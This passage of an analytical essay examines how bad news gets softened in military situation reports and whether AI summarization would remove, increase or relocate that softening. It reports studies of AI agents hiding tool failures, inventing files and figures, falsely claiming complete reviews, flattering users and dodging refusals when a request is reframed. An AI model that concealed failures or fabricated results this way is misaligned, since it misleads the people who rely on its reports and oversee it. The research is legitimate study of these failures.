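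Under some conditions, AI agents add hedges instead. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five AI agents write reports on 43 gaming laptops. Each laptop got one report from a team whose manager could order revisions and one from a team whose manager could only comment. The reports were equally long, but those from teams whose manager could order revisions contained 53 percent more words such as "may" and "could". Their first drafts had not differed in hedging from the other teams' reports, so the extra hedges came from the revisions.

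The extra hedges did not make the reports more accurate about the laptops' specifications, and AI judges rated these reports less clear and less useful. So a report full of "may" and "could" does not necessarily convey the doubts of the people who supplied the information. The agent may have added vague hedges and dropped the specific doubt that mattered.

### Agents that conceal their own failures

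An AI agent in a headquarters might also have to query a supply database or check one report against another. If one of these steps fails, an honest report has to include bad news about the agent's own work.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents disclose such failures. They took the idea from research on human subordinates, including Athanassiades's work on upward distortion. They define "agentic upward deception" by comparing the agent's final report with the log of its actions. Each gets a score of 1 if it indicates that the task succeeded and 0 if it indicates failure. Deception occurs when

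score of the report > score of the log

which means that the report indicates success and the log shows failure. Unlike Hubbell's definition of deception, this one does not require an intention to mislead.

The researchers tested 11 models as agents on 200 tasks that could not be completed as asked, for example because a tool was broken. An agent counted as honest if it disclosed the problem or even hinted that it had invented its material.

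| Obstacle | Average rate of non-disclosure | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file failed | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, and the agent used a similar one instead | 54% | 3–90% |
| The agent had no tool to download a file | 72% | 30–98% |
| The file to download did not exist | 61% | 0–83% |

In the last of these tasks, agents created a fake file and passed it off as the download in 45 percent of cases. In another case, an agent looked for a drug's dose in a file, logged "Dose found: None", and then reported a specific dose. An agent that could not reach the supply database might similarly report that B Company has 60 percent of its ammunition. The invented figure could be too high or too low, but brigade would wrongly believe that somebody had checked.

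These rates apply only to tasks that an agent cannot complete, so they don't show how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the models tested.

### Whether newer models disclose more

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 more recent models on work they could have finished. The agents had to review a set of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service, and report how they had carried out the review. The researchers checked the logs to see whether each agent had seen at least one distinctive line from every file, a very low standard for having read a file.

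| Model | Opened every file | Missed files and disclosed it | Missed files without disclosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 36% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 55% |

The last column includes agents that did not report the gap and agents that falsely claimed to have read everything. The false claims were more common, occurring in 36 percent of all runs. The researchers had planted faults in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

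Some agents handed parts of the review to other agents. When the researchers required this, the agents covered more files, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. Agents can also pass a false claim up through such a team. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement, in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (a document on the model's tests and risks), that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in the model's coding work. Both companies now look for the problem, but the cards do not show that they have solved it.

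Rates from different tests are hard to compare because the tasks and the definitions of a false report differ. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that between 13 and 89 percent of failures ended in a false claim of success, depending on the model. Comparisons within a single test are more useful, and they do not show steady progress. In Guo and colleagues' test, GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained specifically to deceive less, disclosed every missing download but concealed a broken file reader in 63 percent of cases. The older GPT-4.1 concealed the broken reader in 28 percent.

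Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, found a similar lack of progress when models had no special instructions. They showed six models a user's request and the record of a failed tool, and people read all 3,600 replies. Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34 percent of its replies, and the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B in only 6 percent. When the researchers told the models to disclose failures, Sonnet's rate fell to 3 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 25 to 6 percent, but two other models still made false claims about 20 percent of the time. Some newer models therefore respond strongly to a request for honesty, but there is little evidence that newer models in general disclose more without one.

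### Fear of blame and its machine counterpart

A captain may send up a false report for fear that the truth would hurt an evaluation, but an AI agent has no career to protect. Guo and colleagues suggest two other causes of false reports by agents. Companies train models to give answers that look complete and helpful, and a failed tool often produces only a short error message, with no guidance on what to do next.

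The required format of an answer affects whether an agent discloses a problem. In many of Guo and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to choose from a list or reply in a fixed format. When they removed this requirement for three models, non-disclosure fell from 88 to 48 percent, from 95 to 73 percent and from 88 to 53 percent. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in three of their models, where the rate of false success was 85 percent when the user demanded a choice between fixed options and close to zero when the request was neutral. An agent limited to a list of options can't report that the file would not open, just as an officer filling in a green, amber and red chart can't include B Company's forecast.

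*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents invented a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response clearly marked the failure. When it did, agents reported the failure honestly. But a clear signal is not always enough. Under some prompts, Zhu and colleagues' models made false claims even though the tool's failure was visible to them.

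These patterns look more like compliance than fear. In the first three models Zhu and colleagues tested, false claims of success were common when the user left no honest option or asked the model to conceal the failure. They stayed near zero when the user was in a hurry or made clear which answer was expected, although agents that reacted to pressure as anxious subordinates do should have made more false claims in those cases too. The comparison is only suggestive, because the different kinds of prompt came with different tasks. None of these experiments tested whether an agent conceals more from a superior who has punished bad news before.

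Training may nevertheless give models an incentive like the captain's. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what graders reward. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that AI judges tend to reward the confident closing statements that accompany false claims of success. If such judges grade a model during training, the model can learn that a confident report scores better than admitting failure. The officers Wong and Gerras interviewed had a similar reason to report full compliance.

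This difference affects how a superior can get bad news reported. A general who promises not to punish it may get franker reports from captains, but an agent has no fear of punishment to begin with. Telling captains to disclose failures does little to protect their careers, but when Guo and colleagues gave three models that instruction, non-disclosure fell by 33 to 48 percentage points. The models still left 25 to 50 percent of the failures unreported.

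## Does AI remove the softening, increase it or move it?

An AI agent has no career to protect, but it can still lose or conceal bad news, so putting one between two headquarters could make a general's briefing better or worse. It would help to measure the share of a company's problems that its commander reports and the share of those reported problems that reaches the general. If B Company has ten problems, its commander reports eight and the general hears of two, the commander has passed on 80 percent of the problems and the staffs have passed on 25 percent of those reported to them.

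Removal, increase and relocation predict different changes in these shares once an army introduces an AI summarization layer.

| Answer | Problems that companies report | Reported problems that reach the general |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | As many as before, or more | Many more |
| Increase | As many as before | Fewer |
| Relocation | Fewer, if the filtering moves to the company's entry | More survive where the model replaces a staff, but fewer survive at some other point |

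An army could test these predictions by giving the system to a randomly chosen half of its brigades and comparing the reports from both halves with depot records and inspections. It would also have to measure how much good news was lost, to tell softening from filtering in general. No armed force appears to have published such a trial, so the evidence for each answer comes mostly from civilians. More than one answer can be right, because AI could change both where bad news disappears and how much of it does.

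### The case for removal

A staff officer may soften a report because they fear a poor evaluation, want the brigade's plan to look successful, or have only 40 words left. A language model has no evaluation to fear and did not draw up the plan. It can also read all 36,000 words from the corps's 180 companies within minutes, so battalion, brigade and division don't need to shorten them first. If each of the four staffs passes on 80 percent of the bad news it receives, together they lose about 59 percent, and a model that read the company reports directly would do worse only if it lost more than that. It would also save most of the eight hours that B Company's report took to reach corps.

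Some office workers hope for a neutral messenger of this kind. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran six workshops for *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, in which 13 managers and 10 workers wrote stories about "manager clones", AI agents that imitate managers and act for them. One manager thought people who relay messages are seldom impartial, and several participants imagined that a clone would keep the meaning intact. A worker on a visa described having to explain the rules to her manager, who then had to explain them to his own manager and to human resources. An agent could have given each of them the full explanation. Other participants hoped that workers would tell a clone things they were afraid to tell a boss.

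These stories are evidence of what people want from such agents, not of how the agents behave. Two of the participating workers said they often could not tell whether a clone would convey their contributions faithfully, and a manager who had praised the clones' impartiality expected them to miss what a leader really meant.

There is better evidence that people tell machines more, and some of it comes from soldiers. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, studied members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. The soldiers answered questions about three symptoms of post-traumatic stress on the official form that goes into their military record, on an anonymous computer form, and in conversation with a virtual interviewer on a screen. The 24 soldiers with complete results reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official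 form, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer.

In a second sample, 126 serving and former members of the armed forces reported more symptoms to the virtual interviewer than on the anonymous form (1.21 against 1.05), but the difference was smaller than in the first sample and could have been chance. It was clearer among people with milder symptoms, who reported 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form.

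A sitrep is more like the official form than the virtual interviewer, because a company commander who types a report for the general knows that a person will read it. The researchers had promised the soldiers that nobody would watch the interview and that the recording would stay within the research team. The virtual interviewer also asked open questions and responded with sympathy, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from talking to a machine. In an earlier experiment that Lucas and colleagues cite, people disclosed more when they believed the virtual interviewer ran by itself than when they believed a person was operating it from another room.

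Civilians give similar reasons for opening up. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they did not feel observed or judged. Users of an AI diary in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) said they told it things they would not normally tell other people, which the researchers put down partly to the lack of social consequences. But bad news in a sitrep can have consequences for its writer whether a person or a machine passes it on.

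People also say they would speak up more to a boss that was a machine. Wang, Sun and colleagues, in *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, asked 186 people to imagine disagreeing with a superior who controlled their tasks and pay. On a scale from 1 to 9, their willingness to say so averaged 7.13 when the superior was an algorithm and 6.70 when it was a person. The type of superior explained only about 4 percent of the variation. In a second experiment, the preference for the algorithm disappeared when the problem was conflict between colleagues. A Royal Australian Air Force learning page already teaches that personnel are often more willing to speak honestly to AI leaders. But the participants in these experiments were only imagining a boss, and they were suggesting improvements to someone else's plan rather than admitting that they might lose a battle.

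The argument that AI removes softening is therefore stronger for the staffs in the middle of the chain than for the officer who writes the first report. Replacing the battalion staff with a model removes that staff's fear of reporting bad news, but B Company's commander still answers to the same superiors.

### The case for increase

An AI summarization layer can lose information in addition to what the staffs already lose. Commanders will still write the first reports, and many armies will keep officers at each headquarters to edit the model's output. If an officer has already softened "I do not expect to keep the hill" to a risk, a model that tends to write in a neutral tone can soften it further. Models also drop caveats. Singha Roy and colleagues found that AI research agents often draw conclusions that the evidence they cite does not fully support.

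The second danger comes from using one model everywhere. Suppose the enemy cuts the supply road behind all three brigades of a division, and each brigade staff has a one in five chance of leaving the failed resupply out of its summary. If the staffs decide independently, all three will leave it out less than 1 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all use the same model, and it treats similar reports alike, the chance that all three leave it out and division doesn't learn the road was cut could be close to 20 percent.

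Experiments on forecasting give some idea of how far copies of a model share their errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model answered 50 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean that they always failed on the same questions. A standard formula converts a correlation *ρ* among *N* forecasters into the number of independent forecasters they are worth:

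independent equivalent = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. When the ten traded in a simulated market, they were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 percent of the time. If ten headquarters used the same model and all described the front as calm, their agreement would be similarly weak confirmation. The correlation would probably be lower in a real army, because each headquarters reads different reports, whereas the agents all answered the same questions.

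Buying models from several companies may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures overstate how similar the models are, because an event that surprises everyone counts as a shared error. Three forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

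Sharing a model can even reduce the losses within a single chain. If division's model tends to keep the same kinds of item as brigade's, it will keep most of what brigade's kept. This may be why Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay chains lost little after the first 20 steps. Sharing a model does harm when someone compares summaries from different units, because a warning the model tends to drop will be missing from all of them.

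#### Can an army correct for a constant bias?

Defenders of AI can reply that a machine's bias is easier to correct than a staff's. An army can run a thousand old reports through a model, compare the summaries with what happened, and adjust for the difference. It can't do this with a brigade staff whose officers change every year or two.

A general can correct for bias in AI summaries as long as the bias stays constant. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) separates a bias that is the same for every user from sycophancy, in which the answer follows the user's opinion. The researchers had a model talk with a neutral user, one who agreed with a position and one who disagreed. An army could adapt this by having a model summarize the same company reports three times, for a general who thinks the front is holding, one who thinks it is collapsing and one who has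 expressed no view. If all three summaries are too hopeful by the same amount, the general can correct for that, but no single correction will work if they follow the general's opinion.

How sycophantic a model is also depends on the setting. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), earlier studies found that sycophancy varied with the model, language and topic, and even with whether the user wrote "I believe" or "They believe". Most tests also use a programming interface instead of the product ordinary users see. An army that measured a model's bias through the programming interface might find a different bias when officers used the same model through a chat portal.

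### Where the filtering can reappear

When an AI model summarizes reports in the middle of the chain of command, people still decide what to put into it and how to present its output, so the softening can move to either of those points.

#### The company's entry

In the old chain, the battalion could explain B Company's bad night before anyone more senior heard of it. If the corps commander can open every company's entry within minutes, the company commander has more reason to make the entry look good. Counting seven lightly wounded soldiers as fit would raise the company's count from 78 to 85, which is 65 percent of full strength and enough to change its rating from red to amber.

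The company commander may also use AI to write the entry. One worker in Hu and colleagues' workshops wanted an agent to polish documents before they went to the manager, and imagined using one to frame a message more constructively when she was upset. HRO Today reported a survey of 968 workers by the company Resume Now, in which 61 percent said they had sent their manager a message written by ChatGPT. A commercial survey is weak evidence, and a message written by ChatGPT need not be softer than one written by hand. But if B Company's commander asks a chatbot to make the report "more professional", the chatbot may remove the plea for ammunition before any headquarters sees the report.

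ODIN, the Marine Corps' reporting system, limits softening for some figures by copying them from existing databases. A commander can't round up a number that the system takes directly from a personnel record. But someone still has to update the record, and a unit that is slow to enter its casualties will look stronger than it is.

#### Fields and thresholds

A form's fields limit what a report can include. If ODIN had fields only for the personnel, equipment and logistics data that the U.S. Marine Corps gives as examples, the company commander's forecast would be left out without any officer softening it. The service's forthcoming rewrite of its sitrep order could settle what units must report, and so what they can omit.

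Thresholds can soften reports in a similar way. If headquarters lowered the limit for red from 65 to 60 percent of full strength, B Company would turn from red to amber without gaining a soldier, and so would every other company between 60 and 65 percent. A staff officer who improves a rating affects one unit, while a new threshold applies to all 180 companies. But a threshold is written down, so an inspector can find the change more easily than a few milder words in a battalion summary.

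A report can also have every field filled and still lack most of the facts. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 situation reports by humanitarian organizations with 261 by AI on five natural disasters. Two DeepSeek models wrote the AI reports from English-language social media posts. Other models then judged how fully each report covered 15 kinds of information that professional reports usually contain, such as casualties, food and access.

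For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, one AI judge gave the best group of AI reports 0.827 out of 1 and the professional reports 0.821. The difference was not statistically significant, and the three other AI judges scored the professional reports higher. A reader who checked only whether each topic was covered would have seen little difference between them.

In the three disasters with the most data, however, the AI reports contained only 5 to 11 percent of the numbers in official reports from the same day. For Hurricane Maria, they contained 12.5 percent of the casualty figures. Of the numbers the AI reports did give, 85 to 90 percent appeared in the posts, so the models had not invented most of them. Most of the official numbers were not in the posts. A search matched 14 to 20 percent of them to posts, but Kumar checked a sample by hand and found that most of the matches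 were coincidences and that the search had missed some real ones. Correcting for both errors puts the share at roughly 11 percent.

A better model could not have recovered the rest from the same posts. Kumar's collection was a small sample of social media posts, so the percentages do not apply to other sources, and nobody had softened the posts to please a superior. But a model that reads company entries would have the same limit. If B Company leaves out the failed resupply, a summary can have a complete section on supply and still not mention it. The AI reports also gave their own date and issuing organization less often than the professional reports did. A strength of 78 means little for a company under attack unless the report gives the time of the count.

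#### The prompt and its owner

The corps in the example has 49 headquarters that summarize reports: 36 battalions, nine brigades, three divisions and the corps itself. Normally, all 49 staffs would have to share the same bias for their summaries to be softened in the same way. If they all use one AI prompt, whoever controls the prompt can get the same result by adding "Emphasize progress towards the commander's objectives".

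People may also ask a machine for things they would not ask of a subordinate. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people were more likely to request profitable misconduct from an AI agent than from a human one, and the AI agents were more likely to comply. In their own experiment, people told an agent how strongly to prioritize profit over accuracy when it reported the results of die rolls, and a false report could take money from a charity. A colonel could give a summarizing model a similar instruction without asking it to lie.

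When an AI summary leaves out bad news, it may be unclear who is responsible. Kropp, discussing a study by the consultancy BCG in Fortune (2026), warned against letting people "transfer the responsibility mentally" to AI, because a person has to answer for the process. A captain who leaves a failed resupply run out of a report can be identified and held responsible. If a prompt causes the omission, the officer who wrote the prompt may have moved to another post, and the people using it may never have read it.

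The prompt's owner may also choose which documents the model can search. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that the more faithfully a model follows the material it retrieves, the more likely its answer is to share that material's slant. If the model can search battalion summaries but not company reports, making it more faithful to its sources will only make it repeat the battalions' softening more exactly.

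#### The briefing written for the commander

Ghafouri and Ferrara's anxious messages often turned hopeful at the step written for a human reader, and other research suggests that who the reader is also matters. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models judged people's accounts of their own conduct, first as independent evaluators and then in replies to those people. In one example, a model called someone's failure to disclose a connection to a defendant unethical and a breach of duty. When it addressed that person, it wrote only that disclosure might have been beneficial. Across the experiments, models sometimes softened their criticism when they addressed the user, but more often they withheld it. They were even less critical when told that the user had been feeling sad.

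A general reading about a failed resupply plan may have approved it. An AI summary might call the plan unsound when written for a historian but mention only the difficult road when written for that general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists omission and matching the user's level of certainty among the forms of sycophancy. The same company reports might therefore produce a more confident briefing for a general who is sure of holding the hill than for one who is worried.

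An assistant that knows its user's views well may shift its answers further towards them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested whether past conversations made models' answers reflect the user's political views. The conversations alone had no clear effect. But when they gave the model a very accurate picture of those views, its answers moved towards them by a quarter to half a point on the rating scale. A commander's opinions about a campaign may be easier to learn than a stranger's politics, since orders and earlier briefings contain many of them.

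This effect depends on the design of the assistant's memory. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a memory system that kept the assistant's own positions in its summaries of past conversations was less sycophantic than any ready-made system tested, and it remembered facts equally well.

#### The commander's own questions

Officers can also ask a system for what they want to know instead of waiting for a briefing. The Marine Corps' order makes ODIN the official tool for "custom report generation" as well as for sitreps. A general who asks which battalions are ready to attack may get a correct list but learn nothing about Hill 214.

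Loaded questions are a further problem because many systems search for documents that resemble the question, then write an answer from them. Liu and Ye (2026) argue in *Beyond Semantic Relevance* that a question with a false premise tends to bring up documents that support that premise. For example, "Why has resupply improved?" would favour reports of successful runs. Liu and Ye trained a system to look for documents strong enough to correct the user, and it did better than standard search methods on misleading questions.

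Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, measured how much the wording of a request can change a report when the data stay the same. They gave a model summaries of four invented studies and asked for an analysis using four different prompts: one was neutral, one asked for strict honesty, one told the model to be as critical as possible, and one told it to make the strongest positive case. None asked for a false statement. They ran each combination of study and prompt 30 times, and an AI judge checked whether the conclusion was wrong.

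| What the data supported | Neutral | Strict honesty | As critical as possible | Strongest positive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Good evidence of no effect | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

Only 5 of the 480 responses made a result look better than it was. The model's mistakes were mostly of two other kinds. When told to be critical, it cast doubt on a real effect. When asked for the positive case with too little data, it usually declined to claim an effect but wrote too confidently that there was none. If two patrols found no enemy in a large valley and a general asked for encouraging signs, the model might make the second mistake and report that the valley is clear, when two patrols are too few to tell.

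The experiment is also a warning to commanders who try to avoid softening by demanding the worst news. The critical prompt made the model reject good evidence 97 percent of the time, while the neutral one produced almost no errors. Balani and Panda used extreme wording, invented data and an AI judge, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary briefings. The more useful finding is that no prompt distorted the conclusion when the data had a clear flaw, and most of the errors came where the evidence was thin, as it often is in war.

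Blunt requests for good news may be less risky than subtle ones, because an AI may refuse them. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two AI coding agents analysed data from studies that had found little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for statistically significant results on the grounds that this would be scientific misconduct. They carried out the same search for a better result when the researchers presented it as a way of reporting uncertainty. Similarly, an AI might refuse to write a false report for a general, but a general who asked for "the full range of plausible assessments" could receive the hopeful end of the range and quote it.

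### Comparing the arrangements

The retention formula can show how much these possibilities matter. All the rates below are illustrative. A human step keeps 80 percent of the bad news, a good model keeps 95 percent and a poor model keeps 60 percent. The company commander's own report counts as a step, because a commander who knows of ten problems may report only eight.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Bad news that arrives |
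|---|---|---|
| Company commander and four human staffs | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 33% |
| A poor model replaces one staff | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 25% |
| A good model replaces one staff | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 | 39% |
| Good models replace all four staffs | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 | 65% |
| One good model reads the company reports directly | 0.8 × 0.95 | 76% |
| The same, but company commanders report only half their problems | 0.5 × 0.95 | 48% |

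Replacing a single staff with a model makes little difference, even if the model is very good, because the other people in the chain still lose most of the news. Skipping the staffs helps far more. If company commanders respond by hiding half their problems, much of the gain disappears, but the general still learns more than from the old chain. The direct arrangement would do worse than the old chain only if commanders reported less than about 35 percent of their problems.

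That comparison leaves out the general's limited time. If each of the 180 companies reported three problems, a model that kept 95 percent would list 513. Someone or something would have to shorten that list. If the final briefing included only two in five of the listed problems, the share of bad news reaching the general would fall from 76 to 30 percent, slightly below the old chain. Battalion and brigade staffs also do more than shorten reports. They can check a figure by telephone or send B Company ammunition without involving the general.

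Models with the same average can also carry different risks. A model that keeps 95 percent of bad news might lose one problem in twenty at random, or it might miss the same kind of problem every time. If it never classed a commander's forecast of defeat as important, the general would receive no such forecasts from B Company or any of the other 179.

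## Ways to keep bad news visible

Neither staff nor an AI model can pass on bad news that the company commander never wrote down, so an army that wants its generals to hear it has to first address the commander's reasons for leaving it out.

### Protecting the person who reports

Civil aviation has the best-known system for keeping bad news visible. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and barely escaped. United warned its own pilots, but not those of other airlines.

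The next year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking pilots and controllers to report hazards and near misses. Many were wary, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which can't suspend licences, has collected the reports and removed the names. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime. People have sent in more than a million reports. Many professionals will evidently admit mistakes when it is safe, though the total doesn't show how many they still keep to themselves.

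The US military makes a similar separation after aircraft accidents. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use that testimony to punish anyone. A second investigation collects evidence for legal and disciplinary purposes.

Both systems would need changes to work for B Company. NASA can delete a pilot's name because other pilots can learn from the mistake without it, but battalion has to know which company is about to lose its hill. An army could instead promise that nothing in a prompt and truthful sitrep will count against its writer, while still holding commanders responsible for problems that an inspector finds first. But a poor commander could then escape blame for a lost hill by reporting it quickly. If the promise covers only the act of reporting, battalion can still remove a commander for losing the hill, so commanders still have some reason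 to stay silent.

The battalion commander who reads the sitreps also rates the company commander, and can't forget them when doing so. An army could forbid raters to cite sitreps and readiness colours, and make them rely on visits and inspections. This would ease some of the pressure that officers described to Wong and Gerras, but raters would need more time, and those who lacked it might fall back on reputation. No one has tested whether either rule would make sitreps franker.

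### Officers sent to see for themselves

A general can also send a trusted observer to look at one part of the army and report directly back. The historian Martin van Creveld called this the "directed telescope". *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985), a study for the US Army's staff college, traces the practice from Alexander the Great to the Second World War. Napoleon read routine reports but found them short on detail and sometimes biased, especially about morale and leadership. He once sent an aide to a subordinate's corps to report on its infantry, artillery, supplies, hospitals and current rumours.

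Without such observers, British army headquarters in the First World War depended on telephone and telegraph messages from divisions that were themselves too far back to see the fighting. The army lost almost 60,000 men in one day at the Somme, and its commanders took days to grasp the scale of the defeat. After Passchendaele, a senior staff officer learned what the ground had been like and asked, "Why was I never told about this before?" Bernard Montgomery, then a young major, overheard him and vowed never to be so ignorant if he rose to high command.

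In the next war, Montgomery kept six to eight liaison officers, mostly majors, at his headquarters. They drove to the front after the morning briefing, asked about casualties, ammunition and the next day's plans, and reported to him in person, and he questioned them hard. Most had no ambition for a military career, so they had less to lose by bringing bad news than a company commander would. The work was dangerous, and a large proportion of them died.

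Griffin concludes that the value of such observers far outweighed the problems they caused. The cases are good evidence that observers bring back news that routine reports omit, but weaker evidence that they improve results, because Griffin wrote mostly about famous commanders, chose cases based on what the college's library held, and did not compare similar armies with and without observers.

#### Resentment and interference

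Units often saw observers as spies, sometimes with good reason. In the First World War, the French commander Joseph Joffre dismissed many subordinates after adverse reports from his liaison officers. A commander who expects a bad report to lead to dismissal will show visitors the best platoon. German staff officers in the same war visited the same stretch of front every week and heard franker criticism as the units came to accept them. But an observer who likes a unit may start to protect it.

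During the Second World War, the British Phantom service put radio patrols with divisions and forward units. The patrols could send only facts, not their own conclusions, and had to name the source of every message. Phantom detachments at corps picked up the same transmissions, so corps and army usually got the news at about the same time, often within half an hour of the event.

General George Patton's Third Army sent its patrols' reports straight to army headquarters. Corps staffs disliked finding that the army knew more than they did. The patrols reassured their hosts by letting a division staff officer approve each message before they sent it. But that gave the division a chance to remove bad news, which the patrols were partly meant to prevent. Phantom's method of telling everyone at once looks better, because it removes much of the grievance without giving anyone a veto. After the war,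 General Dwight Eisenhower praised the American patrols but warned that careless use could make them "a most objectionable thing" and harm relations between commanders.

*Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' current doctrine on command, *MCDP 6* (1996), also warns that misusing a directed telescope can damage subordinates' trust. It therefore recommends using the telescope, which can be a person or a sensor, to add to regular reports rather than replace them.

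If a corps commander has eight observers and each visits one company a day, each of the 180 companies would wait about three weeks between visits. Observers are more effective as a deterrent. If they choose companies at random, a company commander who softens every sitrep for a month has about a 74 percent chance of receiving at least one visit.

#### Reports that skip an echelon

Skip-echelon reporting takes less effort. B Company could send its sitrep to battalion and brigade at the same time, so that brigade could compare the original with battalion's summary. The main risk is that a general who can open any company's report may start giving that company orders. Critics call such officers "tactical generals". The company then takes orders from two levels of command, and its commander has a new reason to write as little as possible. One safeguard is to let senior readers ask battalion about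 a report but not give the company instructions.

#### A separate assessment staff

An army can also give the job of judging progress to people who don't run the campaign. In 1963 the CIA's draft on Vietnam was more accurate than the version the responsible officials preferred. But a separate staff needs a superior other than the campaign's commander, and access to the original sitreps. The analysts at Central Command worked for the commander whose campaign they were assessing, and Pentagon analysts in 1963 could not see the facts behind the reports from Saigon. A separate staff's questions can also create what *Command and Control Theory* calls a "demand cascade", in which each question passes down through several headquarters and adds work for a company that is busy fighting.

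### Why a general can't read everything

If the corps commander received every company's report unedited, no staff or model could soften it, but reading all 36,000 words at 240 words a minute would take two and a half hours. A commander with 20 minutes could read 24 reports and, choosing at random, would have about a 13 percent chance of reading B Company's. Even a list of three problems per company would take 90 minutes to read at ten seconds per problem.

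Marine Corps doctrine distinguishes "supply-push", in which the sender decides what information to send, from "demand-pull", in which the commander asks for it. Information overload comes mainly from supply-push. Demand-pull avoids it, but a commander is unlikely to ask about a position that he or she thinks is safe. An army can combine the two by pushing a few warnings upward and keeping the full reports available on request.

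Suppose nine of the 180 companies are in serious danger. A system flags eight of them, and also flags 10 percent of the other 171 by mistake. The general gets about 25 full reports and can read them in 21 minutes. About two-thirds of the reports are false alarms, and the system has missed one company in danger, but the general reads eight true warnings in the companies' own words.

Some bad news doesn't need to go all the way up the chain. If battalion has spare ammunition and the authority to send it, it can fix B Company's shortage without passing the report higher. The doctrine favours letting the person on the spot decide, partly because relaying information distorts and delays it. Corps still has to know about shortages that many battalions share, since no single battalion can see the pattern.

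### Rules for the summary

A summary needs rules about what it must carry, whether a person or a model writes it. An entry for B Company might look like this:

> Worst unresolved problem: "If they attack tonight the way they did last night, I do not expect to keep the hill." Source: B Company commander, 18:00. This is a forecast, not an observation. The full report is attached.

The entry copies the commander's sentence word for word, so it keeps both the condition and the severity. Software can check the copy by searching for the same words in the original. Xie and colleagues used this kind of check when scoring RI-Bench. Their AI judge had to quote the passage behind each verdict, and the verdict overrode a simpler rule-based label only if the quotation appeared in the text. The same check would catch an invented or reworded warning, but it would not catch one that had been left out.

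Copying caveats word for word takes up space. "One driver thinks the road is clear" is seven words, while "The road is clear" is four. A 40-word entry has room for three extra words on one or two claims but not on all of them, so the rule should apply first to claims that would change a decision.

Labelling forecasts matters because an AI system may store its own guesses and later present them alongside facts. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of warships. It gives each new watch officer sensor readings and its own inferences without distinguishing them. Phantom's patrols avoided this problem by sending only facts with a named source. A sitrep can't be limited to such facts, because the commander's forecast may be its most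 important line.

A link to the full report helps a reader check the summary only if the reader opens it and is willing to disagree with the summary. In RI-Bench, agents typically opened every file they had, but the second agents rarely disagreed with the first.

#### A compulsory field for the worst problem

A compulsory field for the worst problem stops a staff from filling all its space with successes. Software could refuse to send a summary while the field is blank. Richard and colleagues describe rules of this kind, which a program checks before an AI agent's action takes effect. The program can check that the field is filled in, but not that the entry describes the worst problem, so a nervous commander could enter a minor supply shortage instead.

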